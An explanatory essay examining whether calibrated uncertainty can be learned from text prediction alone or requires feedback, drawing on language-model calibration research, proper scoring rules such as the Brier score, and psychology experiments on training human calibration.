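# Can calibrated uncertainty be learned from text alone, or does it require feedback?

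## What do "calibrated", "text alone" and "feedback" mean here?

A speaker is calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, about 70% of the claims they hold with 70% confidence turn out to be true. Forecasters and statisticians have checked for calibration for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large collections of writing and often state falsehoods in the same tone as facts, so calibration now matters to the people who build them. Researchers disagree about how a learner becomes calibrated, and in particular about whether reading is enough.

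In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write that humans learn the value of expressing uncertainty "in the school of hard knocks", by suffering the consequences of being wrong. Language models, they argue, are mostly scored on exams where "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

The other camp holds that predicting text already gives the learner feedback. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on question-answering tasks. Their explanation is that miscalibration also makes text prediction worse. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time could predict better by lowering its confidence, and training should find such an easy improvement.

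These two papers conflict less than their slogans do. Kalai and colleagues also expect a model trained only to predict text to be calibrated. They object to what models say when asked a question, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured the probabilities the answers come from.

### Scoring a forecast

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes the usual check on calibration, the reliability diagram. It groups many past forecasts by their stated probability and plots how often the event happened in each group against that probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on or close to the diagonal. One of the paper's examples is rain at Niamey, Niger, in summer 2016. On days when the European weather centre's system gave rain a chance of roughly 17% to 38%, it rained about 12.5% of the time, which puts those points well below the diagonal.

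This method's results can depend heavily on the number of groups. For another forecast at Niamey, the diagram looked drastically different with nine, ten or eleven groups. Expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, also depends on the grouping, so small differences in it deserve little weight.

Calibration also differs from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. Someone who gets 70% of a quiz right and says "70%" after every answer is perfectly calibrated, but their stated confidence doesn't help you decide which answers to trust. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC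 is how often the bet wins, so random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The Brier score reflects both properties in a single number. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose a speaker gives ten answers, each at 80%, and seven are right. Each right answer adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total and each wrong one adds (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the score is (7 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.22. If the speaker had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21.

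(Ten answers prove little, of course. A perfectly calibrated speaker who says 80% ten times gets seven or fewer right in about a third of such runs.)

The same calculation for other stated numbers, with seven right out of ten throughout:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Plain gap (not squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
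| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

For any stated probability *p*, the mean Brier score here is 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)², which is smallest at *p* = 0.7. If 0.7 is what the speaker believes before the answers come in, the same formula gives the score they should expect from each possible report, and reporting their true belief gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Glenn Brier remarked that nobody could "game" his score. Log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The plain gap in the last column is not proper, because a speaker who believes 70% gets the best expected score by claiming 100%. Whether a scoring rule encourages honesty or exaggeration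 can therefore depend on whether the error is squared.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) gives the general version of the formula, in which the Brier score is the sum of a reliability term, for miscalibration, and a sharpness term, for the uncertainty that remains once the forecast is known. In the example, miscalibration contributes 0.01 and the remaining uncertainty contributes 0.21. Discrimination reduces the remaining uncertainty. If the speaker had instead given 100% to five answers, all right, and 40% to the other five, of which two were right, the score would have fallen to 0.12. These forecasts would be far more useful than those of the speaker who always says 70%, though both speakers are equally well calibrated.

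### How a language model is trained

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Developers split a huge corpus into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Say the passage so far is "The capital of Australia is", and the model gives 60% to "Canberra" and 30% to "Sydney". The log loss is 0.51 if the author wrote "Canberra" and 1.20 if the author wrote "Sydney". An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to give the author's word slightly more probability. The passage then continues with the author's word, whichever word the model favoured. A model with no training beyond this is called a base model.

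Supervised fine-tuning keeps that procedure and changes the text. Developers collect questions with the answers they want, and train the model to reproduce those answers token by token. The answers are fixed before this training begins, and nothing the model would have said changes them. They can include expressions of doubt. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), for example, researchers fine-tuned reasoning models to state a number taken from a calibrated reading of their own internal state. The models learned from fixed examples, but someone had to mark answers right or wrong to calibrate that reading, so the examples contain information from those grades. The claim that text alone is enough concerns static text, a fixed body of writing by others that nothing the learner says can change, so it doesn't cover examples like these.

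In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and each answer receives a reward. The reward comes from human ratings, from another model trained to predict such ratings, or from an automatic check against a known solution. Training makes highly rewarded answers more probable and poorly rewarded ones less probable. The automatic check usually returns only right or wrong, so, as Sarfati and colleagues point out, a wrong answer gets the same reward whether the model gave it confidently or cautiously. Some researchers build the reward from a proper scoring rule instead.

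The chatbots that people use have usually been through all of these stages, so their confidence, whether well or badly calibrated, is poor evidence about what text alone can teach. Base models matter most for that question.

### Where uncertainty can show

A language model's uncertainty can appear in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, in a signal inside the model, or in the text it produces, including refusals to answer. Much of the disagreement over whether language models "know what they don't know" comes from treating these three as the same thing.

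The probabilities are easiest to read off a multiple-choice question, where one token (A, B, C or D) is the whole answer. Open questions are harder because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues sample many answers to the same question, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. If seven of ten samples mean Paris, the confidence is 70%. Semantic calibration means that this share matches how often the most common answer is right. The model doesn't state this number, so a user who receives a single answer won't see it.

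To find an internal signal, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's intermediate computations whether its answer will be right, without changing the model. Sarfati and colleagues did this with a forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, and compared the probe with the probability that the model wrote at the end of each forecast. The two discriminated about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), but the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. For example, forecasts that the model stated at 93% came true 70% of the time.

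The researchers fitted the probe to forecasts already marked right or wrong, so at least part of its calibration came from those marks. Its calibration therefore doesn't establish that the model held a calibrated belief and misreported it, as the paper's title suggests. The model did supply information that separates its better answers from its worse ones, but its stated numbers contained about as much of that information as the probe's did. In two other models, whose weights the researchers did not change, the probes separated better answers from worse ones more accurately than the stated numbers did on the full test sets. For one of the two, that advantage became statistically uncertain once the researchers removed cases where the answer had leaked into the reasoning.

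A model's stated confidence can differ greatly from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared the ratings with the probabilities of the chosen answers. The average correlation for individual questions was only 0.135. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether stated confidence or probabilities are better calibrated, and shows that the ranking can change with the method of measurement, even on identical answers.

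Abstention, or declining to answer, also involves acting on confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded two kinds of confidence: the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to be calibrated, and a verbal rating that the model gave separately. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Both kinds of confidence predicted which questions a model would decline. The verbal rating improved on the prediction from probability alone, although it was worse at predicting whether the answer was right. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, the researchers also altered the internal activity. Shifting it towards the pattern typical of high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting it the other way made it abstain more.

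So abstention in these models depends partly on confidence and partly on a separate threshold. Two models with identical confidence will behave differently if one declines to answer when its confidence is below 30% and the other when it is below 60%. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. All of these models had training beyond text prediction, so the experiment cannot show where the thresholds came from.

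### What a learner can be told

"Feedback" can mean at least two things, and what a reader gets by predicting text may be a third. The Australian example can illustrate all of them.

A learner who reads "The capital of Australia is" and guesses the next word then finds out what the author wrote. This signal is about a sentence that someone else had already written.

Outcome feedback tells a learner whether its own answer was right, as when it says "Sydney" is the capital of Australia and is told that this is wrong. This feedback carries no penalty by itself, but it can still teach calibration, because a learner that keeps count will notice, for example, that the answers it was 80% confident in are right only 70% of the time.

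Consequences are rewards or penalties that depend on what the learner did, including whether it answered. Kalai and colleagues propose stating them openly in tests: one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know", and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one, where *t* is the confidence below which the test-taker should decline. For *t* = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A test-taker who is 70% sure expects 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering, and so should decline. Without the penalty, the same test-taker expects +0.7 points and should answer, even though the 70% belief is equally well calibrated in both cases.

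A calibrated learner need not be cautious. Calibration concerns how likely an answer is to be right, but whether to give the answer also depends on how bad an error would be. A learner has to find that out from instructions, examples or the consequences of its own errors. Experiencing consequences doesn't always make a learner cautious, since an exam with no penalty for wrong answers rewards guessing.

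In reinforcement learning, a single number is often both the grade and the consequence, so the two are easy to confuse. If a wrong answer and an "I don't know" both earn zero, the model has in a sense been graded, but the reward doesn't favour admitting ignorance over a bad guess.

### Is the pretraining loss itself feedback?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025), that text prediction has no goal and no ground truth. He said that a learner from experience does something and sees what happens, while a language model in training is shown what a person did in some situation, with the implicit suggestion that it should do the same. Patel objected that the model does make a prediction about the next token, and is then updated according to how surprising the actual token was. Sutton replied that the next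 token is "what they should say", not what the world gives back in response.

Patel returned to this point in a follow-up essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which the model makes a guess and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the true token. He concedes that the model is only learning what a human was likely to say, but thinks it is more useful to ask whether such learning helps a model learn from ground truth later. Scott Alexander goes further in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, arguing that people predict their next sense data on the same level that a language model predicts tokens.

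Part of Sutton's argument fails because a prediction can be graded even if the predictor cannot influence the outcome. Sutton emphasizes that a model cannot influence the tokens it predicts. But a weather forecaster cannot influence the rain either, and we can still grade the forecast by whether it rains. Pretraining loss grades a model in the same way, using a proper scoring rule to compare the probabilities it assigned with the token that came next. In one respect this is more informative than a reward, because it identifies the correct token, whereas a reward often shows only how well the chosen answer did.

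The remaining difference is what the forecast is about. A weather forecast is checked against the weather, while a language model's forecast is checked against the next word an author wrote. When authors are reliable, predicting their words is nearly the same as predicting the facts, so a model that learns to expect "Canberra" as the capital of Australia has learned something about Australia. When authors are unreliable, the loss still rewards the model for matching what they write. If seven in ten writers repeat a popular error in a given context, a model that gives the error a 70% probability scores better than one that gives it 5%. That 70% is perfectly calibrated as a prediction of what writers will say, but far too high as a probability that the claim is true.

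Pretraining also never scores a claim the model made. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) complain that people often conflate training, in which the model always continues from the real text, with generation, in which it continues from its own words. A model that gives "Sydney" 30% in training gets a slightly higher loss and then continues from "Canberra", the word in the text. It hasn't asserted "Sydney" to anyone, so nobody corrects it. This also limits Alexander's parallel, because what a person senses next often depends on what they have just done.

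By the definitions above, the pretraining loss provides outcome feedback on the model's predictions of other people's writing, but not on its own claims. It also doesn't reward or penalize the model for choosing to answer or decline. When an author writes "I don't know", the loss depends only on how much probability the model assigned to that author writing those words, not on whether the model could have answered.

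## How do people become calibrated?

Psychologists who think that feedback teaches calibration often compare weather forecasters with physicians. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler showed in 1977 that American forecasters gave probabilities of rain that closely matched how often it rained. In 1981, Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead used chest X-rays to check how well physicians at an outpatient clinic had estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. The estimates were far too high. Most of the patients the physicians considered most likely to have pneumonia did not have it.

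The usual explanation for forecasters' better calibration is that they find out the next day whether it rained, while physicians often never learn whether a diagnosis was right. But other differences between the two groups could also contribute. American forecasters had published numerical probabilities of rain since 1965, so by 1977 many had a lot of practice, whereas physicians rarely put a percentage on a diagnosis. Forecasters also had computer guidance to start from. Pneumonia was much rarer among these patients than rain is in most American cities, and people tend to overestimate rare events. Missing a case of pneumonia is also usually worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so physicians may have raised estimates that were supposed to reflect only how likely the disease was.

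So the comparison is only weak evidence that feedback produces calibration. Experiments that give feedback to some people and withhold it from others provide better evidence.

### Training with feedback

Untrained people are usually overconfident about general-knowledge questions of moderate difficulty. According to *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, answers held with 90% confidence are typically right only about 75% of the time. The gap depends on how hard the questions are. According to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, overconfidence is greatest when people do little better than chance, and people who get more than 80% right are often underconfident. In one study it describes, people got about 47% of their predictions right, slightly worse than chance, but their average confidence was 65%.

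In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to improve people's calibration with intensive practice. In the first experiment, people attended 11 sessions. In each, they answered 200 questions, gave a probability that each answer was right, and then received detailed feedback on their calibration. The second experiment had only three sessions. The two experiments trained 24 people in total.

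Calibration improved considerably, almost entirely after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of the participants had already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took the speed of this learning as a sign that people had simply adjusted the numbers they reported. Someone who discovers that the answers they rate at 90% are right 75% of the time can start saying 75%, which corrects their calibration without improving their discrimination. Koriat and colleagues added that the result doesn't rule out a deeper problem in how people weigh evidence when they judge their confidence.

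*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) partly explains why anyone would need feedback to make such a simple adjustment. It concludes that a person whose probabilities are consistent should always expect to be calibrated if they know how every earlier event turned out before judging the next one. Without that knowledge, such a person judging a set of similar events should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent of each other.

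Answers that rely on the same source may not be independent. Suppose you have to say which city is larger in each of a hundred pairs, and you rely on the same half-remembered atlas every time. You think there is a 5/7 chance that the atlas was reliable and you will get 90% right, and a 2/7 chance that it was badly misleading and you will get 20% right. Your probability for each answer should then be 5/7 × 0.9 + 2/7 × 0.2 = 0.7. But you already know that you won't be right 70% of the time, because the figure will be close to either 90% or 20%. You can't find out which by thinking harder about the cities. If someone marks your first ten answers, though, you will probably have about nine right or about two, and you can adjust your confidence in the other ninety.

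Kadane and Lichtenstein concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". Their result shows that people who are miscalibrated without feedback need not be reasoning badly. But it also explains how the first marked session helps trainees, by giving them information about how reliable their own sources and hunches are.

### Does feedback improve self-knowledge or only the numbers?

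Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, reported that feedback could improve metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The final analysis included 61 people recruited online. On each trial, a participant saw two images, chose the brighter one and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The computer kept adjusting the brightness so that everyone was right about 75% of the time.

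Training took eight sessions of 270 trials, and every participant received points after each block of 27. For 29 people, the points depended on how well their confidence matched their accuracy, measured as one minus the Brier score. For the other 32, the points depended on how difficult their trials had become. In a final session without feedback, the first group's calibration scores were higher than at the start, and the second group's were lower. The first group had also improved on a memory test of recognising words or shapes they had seen before, although they had trained only on brightness.

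Simply learning how the rating scale worked could explain much of this. The scoring rule treated a rating of 1 as a 0% chance of being right, 2 as 33%, 3 as 67% and 4 as 100%. In the first session, participants had only been told that 1 meant "very low confidence", and many would reasonably have used it for a pure guess, which is right half the time when there are two options. They could gain a lot just by learning to use higher numbers. At 75% accuracy, a participant who rates every answer 2 scores 0.64 on average, while one who rates every answer 3 scores 0.81, even though neither can tell which answers are wrong.

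*Metacognitive Improvement* (Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the original data and found such a jump in the calibration-feedback group, whose average confidence rose abruptly between the last five trials of the first session and the first five of the next. Rewards for good ratings also began after the first session, so they may have contributed to the jump.

Carpenter and colleagues had foreseen part of this objection. They also measured discrimination, adjusted for task performance, and found that it had improved in the group given calibration feedback. In their simulations, a general rise in confidence made this measure worse. But when Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with 18 new people, using rewards in every session and a consistent 50% to 100% scale, discrimination did not improve. Their analysis favoured no improvement over improvement by about six to one.

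Rouy and colleagues tested a small sample of eighteen people and compared them with the original control group rather than recruiting a new one. Because they tested whether discrimination improved, their result suggests that people became better calibrated mostly by learning how to use the rating scale, not that the gain in calibration was illusory. Learning the scale may also explain the transfer to memory, because the memory test used the same four ratings.

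A much larger experiment supports this reading. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) ran two studies of a perceptual task with 518 adults in total and told about half of them after every trial whether they had been right. The feedback improved the calibration of their confidence, which the researchers attribute to a change in strategy, but even after seven days of training it did not improve their perception or their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

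These participants received feedback only on their answers, yet their calibration improved, while that of Carpenter and colleagues' control group got worse. This is probably because the controls couldn't tell from their points how often they were right. The points reflected how difficult the trials had become, and the computer held accuracy at 75% throughout, so a participant's points could rise without their accuracy changing.

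### Making predictions, and acting on them

Perhaps people would become better calibrated just by stopping to think about how well they will do. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested this with a memory game. Participants dragged numbered circles out of a box in order and had to remember to drag a few special circles to a different side from the rest. They could rely on memory and earn 10 points for each special circle they got right, or set reminders and earn fewer points for each. Someone who remembers 60% of the special circles unaided and gets all of them right with reminders should use reminders only when they earn more than 6 points per circle. People who underestimate their memory will therefore use reminders too often.

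In the first experiment, 164 participants did five practice trials. Half of them predicted their score before each trial, then saw the prediction next to their actual score, with a note on whether they had overestimated or underestimated. When everyone then predicted their accuracy for the main task, the trained group was off by an average of 16 percentage points and the control group by 26. The trained group also made better use of reminders, as they began choosing them at a value about 0.8 points below the level where it made sense, compared with 1.6 points for the control group.

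In the second experiment, with 416 participants, people who only practised missed by 25 points on average, and people who also made predictions but never saw their scores missed by 28. Seeing the actual score after each prediction reduced the miss to 18. Also telling people that they had been overconfident or underconfident made no further difference (19 points). Making predictions was therefore not enough without seeing the scores, but the experiment doesn't show whether the predictions were necessary, because no group saw its scores without making them.

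This second result is weaker than it looks. Ngai and Gilbert preregistered a measure that counts overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative, and the training had no significant effect on it. The improvement appears only in an analysis they hadn't registered, which measures the size of the errors regardless of direction. There is a good reason to prefer this analysis, since useful feedback should raise some people's confidence and lower other people's, and these changes cancel out in the registered measure. The evidence on reminders is weaker still, because the difference among the four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), although the trend across them was significant.

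In this experiment, even the people who made predictions without seeing their scores reduced their average miss from 28 points before the main task to 19 points after it, which complicates the case for feedback. They may have noticed some of their own lapses while playing, in which case the task itself gave them crude, unplanned feedback.

Better calibration doesn't always change behaviour. Ngai and Gilbert describe an earlier study by Engeler and Gilbert in which nine trials of similar training improved people's predictions but didn't change their use of reminders. The newer experiments added a £1 bonus for players in the top half and used a more sensitive version of the game, and either change could explain why the training affected decisions this time. The bonus is a plausible reason because people may set reminders partly to avoid the effort of remembering, even when they know exactly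 how good their memory is.

The amount of feedback seems to matter too. In another study that Ngai and Gilbert discuss, seeing a single comparison between their predicted and actual scores improved participants' calibration in only one of four kinds of task. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's participants gained nearly all of their improvement from one round of feedback, but that round covered 200 answers.

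### When feedback misleads

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones. In a kind environment, learners see accurate outcomes from cases representative of those they will later judge. Forecasting the next day's rain is among the kindest professional tasks. In a wicked environment, outcomes are missing, late, distorted or unrepresentative, so experience can make people more confident without making them more accurate.

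Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century physician who was admired for diagnosing typhoid before any symptoms appeared, by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them. He would have looked very well calibrated on a plot of his confidence against the outcomes. The feedback was prompt and clear, but his own actions had produced the outcomes.

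A more common problem is that people see only some of the outcomes. A manager might be 90% sure that each person she hires will do well, and equally sure that each person she rejects would have done badly. If 90% of her recruits do well, that supports her first belief. But even if 70% of the people she rejected would also have done well, she would never find out, however many years she spent hiring. A physician who X-rays only the patients who seem likely to have pneumonia has a similar problem. He finds out when a patient he suspected of having it is healthy, but not when a patient he sent home is sick.

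People who learn the outcomes of only some of their cases can be well calibrated on those cases and badly calibrated on the rest. More experience won't fix this, and may make it worse by raising their confidence in general. They need to learn the outcomes of the cases they would normally leave unchecked. A doctor, for example, could follow up a random sample of the patients they sent home.

Political forecasting is wicked for different reasons. Experts often make vague predictions about distant events and can argue for years about whether they were right. In a long study published in 2005, Philip Tetlock found that political experts were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them. They had little reason to be accurate and rarely received timely, unambiguous feedback. Tetlock later helped run forecasting tournaments meant to fix both problems.

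### Learning confidence from other people

People also learn about their own confidence through conversation. Cecilia Heyes, Dan Bang and colleagues propose in *Knowing Ourselves Together* (2020) that some human forms of metacognition come from culture rather than genes. They suggest that people learn from each other how to notice, interpret and express their own uncertainty.

A child can learn about uncertainty from other people without anyone keeping a record of how often the child is right. When a child hesitates over a sum, a parent who says "you're not sure, are you?" gives the child a word for the hesitation and a reason to pay attention to it. A teacher might later point out that an answer can come to mind easily because it's familiar rather than because it's right. The child will also gradually learn how sure people around them expect a speaker to be before saying "definitely".

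Heyes and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis to be tested, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Learning to express confidence as others do is also different from learning to be calibrated. In experiments where two people make decisions together, partners tend to converge on similar levels of stated confidence. This helps if they are about equally competent, but if one is much less accurate, matching the better partner's confidence makes the weaker one overconfident.

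Even if the hypothesis is right, it wouldn't show that people can learn calibration just by reading. The parent in the example responds to the child's hesitation as it happens. A book can teach a reader what people mean by "probably", but its author can't see when the reader is unsure.

### What instruction can do

The best evidence for instruction comes from the Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, which recruited thousands of volunteers for forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as a leader leaving office by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a course on probabilistic reasoning that took less than an hour and covered habits like starting from how often similar events have happened. In each of the four years, those who took the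 course had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those who didn't.

This is a large and lasting effect for an hour's reading and exercises. But the untrained volunteers were also making forecasts, seeing how events turned out and receiving Brier scores. So the experiment shows what instruction adds when people already get feedback, but not how well instruction works without it. Practice also improved accuracy, largely independently of the training. Later versions of the course even taught people to use feedback by reviewing their forecasts once they knew the outcome.

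Some of the improvement in Brier scores may also have come from better discrimination rather than better calibration, since someone who learns to look up how often sitting presidents lose knows more about the election. The training did reduce overconfidence, but the tournament's forecasters were only slightly overconfident to begin with.

*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) found modest benefits from even shorter training. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. Under half an hour of the app's more challenging training slightly reduced overconfidence and improved both calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so the students had applied some of what they learned to football. However, the study was exploratory, and its result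 depends on statistically matching similar students with each other.

People can also become a little better calibrated without being told whether they were right. Koriat and colleagues found that participants were better calibrated when they wrote down reasons their chosen answer might be wrong before rating their confidence. People tend to search what they already know for evidence that supports their answer, and this task makes them look for evidence against it too.

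The closest test of whether people can learn calibration from text is a small experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* They gave 500 two-choice questions to eight experts, themselves included, who had read the research on the errors people make when judging probabilities. They compared the experts with 12 untrained people and with 15 people from their earlier training experiments who had last received feedback three months to a year before.

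| | Untrained | Trained with feedback | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 12 | 15 | 8 |
| Answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Average confidence minus accuracy | +5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
| Calibration error (mean squared gap; lower is better) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (ideal = 1) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

All eight experts were underconfident. They had learned that people are overconfident and had overcorrected, so their calibration did not differ significantly from that of people who had read nothing on the subject. The people trained with feedback were significantly better calibrated than either group.

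The last row of the table measures how much a person's confidence rises when the questions get easier, as a share of how much it should rise. The experts scored highest. If people get 20 percentage points more of the easy questions right than the hard ones, their confidence should also be 20 points higher on the easy ones. With that difference, the untrained group's confidence rose by about 7 points, the trained group's by 6 and the experts' by 12. Training with feedback had therefore corrected people's overall level of confidence without making them any better at telling easy questions from hard ones. The experts were better at this but still far from ideal. Five of them marked some easy questions as pure guesses but got 65% of those right.

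Lichtenstein and Fischhoff interpreted these results cautiously. The trained group had practised on questions about as difficult as the test, so the correction they learned may have fitted it only by chance. They might have lost their advantage on a much easier or harder test. The experts were also a self-selected group of psychologists and research assistants who knew more of the answers, and nobody had measured their calibration before they took up the subject. Their sensitivity to difficulty may have come from general ability or from years of designing such questions, rather than from reading. The best hint about their earlier calibration is an older test of 19 employees at a similar institute, who knew nothing about calibration research and were severely overconfident.

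The paper nevertheless says that "people can learn from the experience of others", and that readers who now know about both overconfidence and overcorrection should be able to give well-calibrated answers. It offers to analyse the results of the first 40 readers who write in to try.

Readers can learn from research on overconfidence which way most people err, and a good course can teach them to look for base rates and for reasons they might be wrong. But how much they should adjust their confidence depends on the person and on the questions. A third of the people in the original training experiments already used probabilities well on some tasks, and lowering their confidence on those tasks because of the general finding would have made their calibration worse. To find out whether they belonged to that third, participants needed someone to mark a good number of their answers.

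## Why does predicting text produce calibrated probabilities?

The people in the calibration experiments needed someone to mark their answers before they could correct their confidence. In pretraining, the text itself provides much of that feedback. Suppose a base model sees many questions with two possible answers and assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer each time, but the text continues with that answer in only 60% of cases. Its average log loss is 0.6 × (−ln 0.7) + 0.4 × (−ln 0.3) = 0.696. If it assigned 60% instead, the average would be 0.673, and because log loss is a proper scoring rule, no other probability would give a lower average. The model can make this improvement without learning anything new about the questions.

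Training doesn't require the 60% figure in advance. If the model's confidence *p* is expressed as log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is close to the form in which a network computes it, the slope of the average loss is exactly the confidence minus the accuracy, here 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, so it lowers the model's confidence when that is too high and raises it when it is too low, and the slope is zero only when confidence equals accuracy.

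The incentive to calibrate also gets weak well before that. The 10-point gap in the example adds 0.023 to the loss per answer, but a 2-point gap would add only 0.0008. We should therefore expect approximate calibration, with gaps of a few points remaining because closing them would barely improve the loss. Extreme overconfidence raises the loss much more. A model that was 99% confident and right 60% of the time would have an average loss of 1.85.

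A model can predict text badly and still be close to calibrated, as long as no simple adjustment to its finished predictions, such as replacing every 70% with 60%, would reduce its loss by much. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) calls this condition local optimality. It proves that any predictor that meets the condition is close to calibrated, and that any predictor close to calibrated nearly meets it. This condition is weaker than the one in a common argument for expecting calibration, which requires a model to reach the lowest possible loss by giving the true probabilities. The paper points out that real networks probably can't represent those probabilities.

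Kalai and colleagues apply the same idea to whole documents. They take all the strings that a base model gives more than a certain probability, and imagine multiplying their probabilities by a common factor. If the strings' share of real text is larger or smaller than the total probability the model gives them, some factor would lower the loss. The size of the mismatch again equals the slope of the loss. This is a weak form of calibration, as they acknowledge, because it checks one threshold instead of every level of confidence.

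All of this depends on the loss on new text, because a network that has memorised its training examples can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why image classifiers are sometimes severely overconfident while base language models generally aren't. Developers of classifiers care mainly about accuracy and often keep training after the log loss on new images has begun to rise, whereas developers of language models watch the loss on new text and stop before it rises.

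### From words to meanings

The argument so far covers only the next token. Why it should extend to open questions is less obvious, because the training loss doesn't treat "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer. Nakkiran and colleagues set out to explain when pretraining will produce semantic calibration anyway.

In their theory, all the ways of giving one answer form a class, and the model's confidence is the total probability of its largest class. If the largest class is right on 60% of the questions where its total is 70%, the model could multiply the probability of every string in that class by 0.643 and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. The class's total would fall from 70% to 60%, and the relative probabilities of different wordings of an answer would stay the same. The log loss on the full text of the answer would fall by 0.023, as in the case with two answers.

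Theorem 7 of Nakkiran and colleagues generalizes this. It concerns adjustments that raise or lower the probability of the largest class by a factor that depends only on the model's confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated, in the sense of the 70% example, if and only if no such adjustment lowers its loss. The slope of the loss for each adjustment is the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level of confidence, weighted by how strongly the adjustment acts there. If no adjustment lowers the loss, the slope is zero for every adjustment, so the gap must be zero at every level. Conversely, if the gap is zero at every level, the slope is zero for every adjustment. Because the loss is bowl-shaped in the log-probabilities, a point with zero slope is a minimum, so no adjustment can help. Nakkiran and colleagues give the full proof, which covers any way of sorting answers into classes.

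The theorem doesn't explain why training would already have made all these adjustments. For that, Nakkiran and colleagues rely on the conjecture that pretraining teaches a base model any adjustment that lowers its loss and is easy for it to learn. The conjecture is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be anywhere near the best possible. A 2024 paper by Nakkiran, Adam Kalai and three colleagues also gives it some theoretical support. They proved, roughly, that the network with the lowest loss in a large family can't be improved by any adjustment that a somewhat smaller network could compute. But real training isn't guaranteed to find the network with the lowest loss.

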